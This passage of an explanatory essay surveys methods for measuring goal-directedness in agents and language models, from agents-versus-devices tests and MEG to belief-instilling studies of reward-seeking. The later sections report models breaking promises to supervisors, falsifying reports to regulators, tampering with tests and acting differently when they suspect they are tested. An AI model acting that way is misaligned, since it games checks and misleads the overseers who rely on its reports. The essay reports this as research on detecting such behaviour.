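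Baker and colleagues excluded from their analysis the five food-truck scenarios that no belief or desire on their grid could justify. People's explanations of those five routes might be better evidence for choosing between the two accounts than their ratings of the other 73.

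## When do goals predict a system better than a mechanical description?

Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, and the goal of reaching the ground does not. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give an example where the mechanical description does badly, the policy network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. A thermostat falls in between, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

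Inverse planning assumes that the system has a goal and infers which one. Orseau and colleagues also allow for the possibility that it has none.

### Agents and devices

The test compares two large families of hypotheses. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from past inputs and outputs. An *agent* is a goal together with a planner that pursues it. For each family, the observer averages the likelihood of the observed behaviour over all the members, weighted by their priors. If the averages are M_d for devices and M_g for agents, and the two families start out equally probable, then

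P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only candidate goals are to reach one of the balloons. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others, no matter how much worse it is, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. A device's move depends only on what is in the cell in front of it and on its last move. There are 24 such situations, each with its own probabilities for the four moves.

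The table gives the negative logarithm of each average likelihood, so lower is better. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
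| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle going straight to a balloon is an agent. The roundabout route also counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the moves of the triangle in the second row very well, though someone might say that it wants to avoid walls.

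Explaining the change of balloon required a richer model of agents, in which the goal can switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without switching, the agents' score was 92.1, and the device would easily have had the better score.

For the random moves, the test gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. This is misleading because a fair four-sided die would score 138.6, which is better than either family, just as a coin toss scored better than both goals in the corridor.

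### How the answer depends on the priors

Suppose an object moves ten steps in a straight line across open floor towards a balloon, without reaching it. If each step is the single best move towards the balloon, the probability of the path given that goal, averaged over ε, is 1/11. With four equally probable goals, M_g is about 1/44. The device is in the same situation at every step, and which of four moves it makes there has to be learned from the path, which gives M_d = 1/286. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 that the object is an agent, and a rolled ball that followed the same path would get the same odds.

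An observer who knows about rolling balls would add the rule "keep going the same way" to the list of devices. If this rule gets a tenth of the devices' prior, M_d rises to about 0.10, and the odds become more than 4 to 1 in favour of a device, even though the object's behaviour hasn't changed. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. In their subtitle, they call their definition of agency "relative", meaning relative to what the observer knows and can compute.

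A more neutral choice might be to include every computable device and halve its prior probability for each extra bit in its program. But a program can consist of a planner and a goal, so every computable agent also counts as a device. If the shortest planner takes c bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never rise much above 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a "speed prior", which penalises devices for computing time as well as length. Planning takes a lot of time, so a device that imitates an agent is heavily penalised. The agent family isn't penalised for planning time, which creates the opposite problem that almost everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest increasing the prior penalty for long goals, for example by doubling it. The test has no independent way to set this penalty, so a borderline case such as the thermostat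 could be classed as either an agent or a device.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives goal-directedness a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

To work out what a goal predicts, they consider every level of success that an agent could have at it. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it. In an MDP, these are the Boltzmann policies π_β that use the "soft" values of maximum-entropy IRL, one for each β. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

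MEG = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/k) ) ],

where k is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E_π is the average over what the agent actually does.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model mouse does the same. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

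Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to fit. The score is zero if the agent chooses at random or if its actions can't affect the utility. Larger problems allow higher scores, since every decision can add evidence.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident. They mention that one could multiply the score by −1 whenever the agent does worse than chance. The sign is essential for someone who wants to know what the mouse is after.

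When the utility function is known, the algorithm starts with a guess at β, computes the Boltzmann policy and compares its expected utility with the agent's. It raises β if the agent does better and lowers β if the agent does worse. This always leads towards the best β, because the prediction score has only one peak. When the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. It may stop at a local peak, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the best score.

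MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on a windy 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The table shows the scores of policies optimal for goals of different sizes.

| Squares in the goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is mostly weaker evidence of purpose, because more policies reach it. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than its real one predicts its behaviour better. The highest-scoring goal is therefore not always the true one. In the first row, the search should have scored at least 37.8, because it could closely represent the true goal, but it stopped at 34.3.

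In the other experiment, the agents took random actions some of the time. With a randomness setting of only 0.1, the environment's own reward scored 2.4, while the best utility function the search found scored 26.1. This is probably because the agents were as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless mistake, whereas a Boltzmann planner makes serious mistakes less often. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' test err in the same way as the cliff agents, so that test would have suited the cliff agents better.

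Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes, which is the contrived goal again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer choose which variables the utility may depend on, such as the agent's position. They warn that it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. But if the mouse wants something the observer didn't think to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

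Even with the right variables, it can be hard to tell a goal from a step towards it. Suppose an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that its score for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its score for goals about next week.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a similar problem with ordinary goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and one can always describe its goal in finer detail. Swapping the cheese for bread would settle some of these questions, but each new description needs another test. The paper also considers two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other is planning, so the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

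MEG compares a goal only with random behaviour, so it doesn't fully answer the question that Orseau and colleagues asked. The rule "go to the side where the cheese is" predicts the perfect mouse exactly as well as the desire for cheese does. A high score rules out chance, but the observer still has to compare the goal with simple rules.

### Counting the goals that a policy serves

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a goal at all. They draw reward functions at random, find an optimal or nearly optimal policy for each, and measure how often a given policy turns up:

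G(π) = P(π | random reward, then a near-optimal policy) / P(π | random policy).

In the two rooms from earlier, an agent can stay or move in each room, so it has four deterministic policies, and a random draw picks each with probability 1/4. If rewards depend only on the room, the best policy is always to go to the better room and stay there. Each of the two policies that do this is optimal half the time, so G = 2. Never moving, like Dennett's lectern, and always moving, like the program that paces the corridor, are never optimal, so both have G = 0. But if rewards could also depend on the action, pacing could be rewarded, and the pacing program would score above zero.

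Xu and Rivera prefer *sparse* rewards, which are zero or nearly zero in most places. This preference works like a penalty for complexity, because a sparse reward takes less to specify. Pursuing a sparse reward also usually requires looking several steps ahead.

In realistic problems, nobody can list all the policies, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict whether a policy came from a random reward or was itself drawn at random. If the classifier gives the reward a probability of p, then G is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. In random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that were optimal for some reward stayed in the same state less often and reached more of the other states.

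Xu and Rivera also trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on feedback about either every token or one random token per text. A classifier could identify which kind of training a version had received from its internal activity, even on a new set of mathematics problems. Xu and Rivera treat the feedback on one token as similar to a sparse reward, but the comparison is loose because predicting one token requires no planning. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect only the training method, and nothing about goals.

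### When an AI model falls short

A language model that performs badly may lack either the goal or the ability to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

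In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure the blocks any number of times with a noisy ruler. The researchers test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is the whole task, then simulate the towers it would build with the same accuracy. Suppose random towers average 14 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16 cm. The model's score is then (16 − 14)/(17 − 14), or 2/3.

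Most of the models, all released by early 2025, fell short of a full score. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. The score rests on the assumption that a model with all the separate skills can also combine them. If combining them is a separate skill, some of what looks like a lack of effort is actually a lack of ability.

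A model may also fail because it misreads its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square in grids written as text.

Judged by behaviour alone, the model looked fairly goal-directed. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest, and rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the grid had no door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate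 keys with progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to read from the model's internal activity what it represented in each cell of the grid. The probe got about 70 per cent of the cells right. It placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but it did badly on walls. They treated the decoded map as the model's belief and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

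Inverse rational control estimates an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, but here the observer tries to read them directly. This could remove much of the trade-off between beliefs and desires if the model acts on the decoded map, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The evidence that the model acts on the map is mixed. The real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did. The decoded maps did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct. When they edited the model's activity to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once.

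### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can also separate a system's desires from its beliefs by controlling what it believes. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each answer. A model may learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, and it behaves the same either way when these match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set models' beliefs about what the grader rewards so that the two differed.

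Suppose an observer is deciding whether a model wants to please its grader or its developers, and expects it to do what it thinks that party wants nine times in ten. If the model thinks both want honesty, both hypotheses predict honesty equally well, so honest answers don't change the odds between them. If it thinks the developers want an honest report but the grader would prefer a finished task, each choice between the two shifts the odds by a factor of nine.

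To instil a belief, the researchers trained a model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented it as fact. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no examples of that behaviour to copy. Stating the preference in a prompt would have been easier, but a model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test.

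Changing one belief at a time had failed in early trials, as the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore instilled opposite preferences in pairs. In one copy of the model, the grader likes style f and users like the alternative, and in the other copy they have swapped. The measure is

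gap = (rate of f when the grader likes f) − (rate of f when users like f).

The gap is 0 for a model that uses f 70 per cent of the time out of habit, and 1 for a model that always follows the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps in comparisons without the grader changed comparatively little.

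They then tested a choice that matters more. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task done and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

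These results also help show whether a goal describes a model better than a rule does. Some models cheat in programming tasks by tampering with the tests that check their code. This could be a fixed trick, which would make the model a device in Orseau and colleagues' sense, or it could result from a general aim to satisfy the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, another open model from OpenAI, that cheated this way. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so a rule for doing so wouldn't predict the larger gap, but a desire to please the grader would. The effect was much weaker in a second model, Kimi K2.5, where the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

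Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had each trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, a slight lean is weak evidence about which party a model prefers.

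Even a large gap doesn't reveal the model's exact goal. The model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being changed, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give the model beliefs that make the motives lead to different actions.

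### Failed recall, suspicion and changing goals

Low ability affects this method too. A model can act on an instilled belief only if it recalls the belief at the right moment. Højmark and colleagues found that models recalled the documents less reliably in some tasks than in others. A gap near zero may therefore mean that the model has no goal of satisfying the grader or that it didn't recall the belief. Better recall could also make a later version of a model look more reward-seeking than an earlier one. The researchers examined this and several other explanations for the trend in o3 and concluded that none accounted for it.

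A model that suspects it is being tested may behave as it thinks the testers would like. In one transcript, a model's action looked like loyalty to users, but it had reasoned that it should side with them because graders would reward that. Instilling beliefs through training makes the test harder to spot, and the researchers found no clear case of a model doubting those beliefs. They are unsure whether this will hold for more capable models, which might notice that their beliefs have been altered.

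Goals may also differ between contexts. A model might try to satisfy users in conversation and graders in programming tasks, where it received most of its reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and most of their evidence comes from short programming tasks. MEG scores similarly depend on the situations a policy encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first move may receive very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment.

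The goal may even change during a single task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent working alone for long periods can drift from its original objective so gradually that its behaviour changes only subtly. Orseau and colleagues' switching model can follow a jump from one listed goal to another, but it has no hypothesis for a goal that gradually becomes one that isn't listed.
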